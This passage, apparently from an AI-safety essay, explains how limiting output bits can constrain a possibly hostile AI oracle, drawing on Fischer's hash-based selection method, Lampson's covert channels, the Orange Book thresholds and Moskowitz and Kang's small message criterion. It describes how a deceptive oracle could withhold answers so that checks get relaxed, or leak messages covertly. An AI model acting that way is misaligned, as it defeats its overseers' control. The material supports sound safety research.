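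Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) offers a different reply, which allows a long output if the system has little freedom in choosing it. Suppose an engineer wants a computer program that passes a set of tests. Of all the programs short enough to consider, a trillion would pass, and 1,000 of those are dangerous. A hostile oracle that could choose freely among them would pick a dangerous one.

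Fischer's method adds a random requirement:

1. The engineer randomly chooses a *hash function*, which turns each possible program into a number from 1 to a billion.
2. The engineer accepts a program only if it passes the tests and its number is 1.
3. The oracle searches for a program that meets both conditions, and the engineer checks that it does.

About 1,000 of the trillion suitable programs will meet the extra condition. Each dangerous program has a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting it, so the chance that any of the 1,000 dangerous ones does is at most one in a million. The oracle may output thousands of lines of code, but it has only about 1,000 programs to choose from, or 10 bits of choice. The selection bound gives the same result, because it multiplies those 1,000 choices by the one-in-a-billion chance that a random program that passes the tests is dangerous.

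The method works only if dangerous outputs are much rarer than acceptable ones. Fischer argues that they should be, because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise that very few outputs could contain one. Outputs that cause less ambitious harms may be much more common. Suppose the oracle designs a computer network for a hospital, and half of the designs that would pass inspection have a weakness that intruders could exploit. About 500 of the 1,000 remaining designs would then have the weakness, and the oracle could easily pick one.

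The engineer also doesn't know how many programs would pass the tests, and Fischer admits it is unclear how to set the extra requirement. If the requirement is too strict, no program will meet it and the engineer will be tempted to relax it. A deceptive oracle could exploit this by claiming to find nothing until the engineer relaxes it enough. If the hash function produced numbers only up to 1,000, one dangerous program would meet the condition on average. Fischer suggests comparing the answers of several different oracles, though this would fail if they all used the same strategy.

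Mathematical proofs may suit the method well, because a computer can check every step. In the discussion of the post, Fischer agreed that the method could produce a formally verified proof, but warned again about oracles that withhold answers. The oracle might then have a couple of bits of freedom, yet the proof could settle a question mathematicians had worked on for years.

### Covert channels and bits per second

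Computer scientists began limiting programs' output bits long before anyone built a powerful AI system, mostly to protect secrets. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, for example to calculate a tax bill. The customer wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

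Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Others use legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the program's services. The owner has to see the bill, and the program could encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

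A program can also leak data through covert channels, a term from Lampson's paper. For example, it could alternate between heavy calculation and reading from the disk, and another program on the same computer could detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. The signal may be faint, but a suitable code can eventually get the message through.

Lampson's general remedy is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into these channels. The customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could force the program to run at a speed the customer specified. This might mean slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk operations. A less wasteful alternative, for customers who can accept some leakage, is to limit the number of bits that can get out.

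The US Department of Defense later put figures on acceptable leakage in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, which people call the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, grades them by speed:

| Speed of the covert channel | Assessment |
|---|---|
| More than 100 bits per second | High: a system should not be called secure |
| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record its use, wherever possible |
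| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most applications |

The highest threshold was based on the speed of computer terminals at the time, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. The lower thresholds were a compromise, because closing slow channels often slowed the computer for legitimate users as well.

These limits protect large files better than short secrets. At one bit per second, a megabyte of documents would take about three months to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes. Anyone who had already copied the encrypted documents could then read all of them. Even at one bit every 10 seconds, the key would leak in under 22 minutes.

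### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that a channel can leak a short secret even if its capacity is zero. Capacity here means the number of bits per unit of time that a channel can carry in the long run. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second takes 2 ticks, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

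n / (2ⁿ − 1)

which approaches zero as n grows. Yet anyone can use this channel to send 4 bits in 15 ticks without a single error. If a tick lasts a second, 10 bits take about 17 minutes and 30 bits take 34 years. The channel is therefore safe for an encryption key but not for the date of an attack. In a more extreme example, a channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and nothing but noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero.

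Moskowitz and Kang propose a *small message criterion* to supplement capacity. The people responsible for a system decide which leaks they will tolerate, based on the length of the message, the time it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. For example, they might require that nobody can leak a 10-bit message within a day with 90% accuracy. They can tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive.

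A limit on an AI system's output bits per day has the same weakness. A single bit sent on the first day could open the floodgate and barely change the long-run average. The auditor would need to ask what the shortest harmful message is, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do with K, and whether the system could send it within the horizon.

Tighter limits also make a system less useful, and Moskowitz and Kang warn designers against building a "secure brick". They calculate the loss for a database that keeps several copies of its data. When a user with low security clearance requests a change, the database rejects it unless every user with higher clearance agrees. A malicious program with high clearance can leak secrets by rejecting a request to send a 1 and accepting one to send a 0. The low-clearance user sees only the overall result.

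The database can obscure the message by making users reject requests at random. Suppose there are 13 other high-clearance users, and every user rejects a request with probability p. With no random rejections, each request can leak one bit. With p at 10%, the leak falls to about 0.15 bits per request. But an honest user needs the agreement of all 15 users, so a change takes nearly five attempts on average (1/0.9¹⁵). With p at 30%, it takes about 210 attempts.

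Some designs limit leaks with less loss of speed. Moskowitz and Kang describe the pump, a device that passes messages from a low-clearance program to a high-clearance one. The sender needs confirmation that each message has arrived, but the receiver could leak secrets by varying how long it takes to confirm. The pump stores each message and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on the receiver's recent average response time. This makes it very difficult for the receiver to leak even a short message quickly, and the low-clearance program can still work at close to its normal speed if the two programs respond about equally fast.

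Moskowitz and Kang still did not expect designers to eliminate covert channels from practical systems. A technical note from Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, calls their argument reasonable and adds that removing the channels completely would have significant operational drawbacks.
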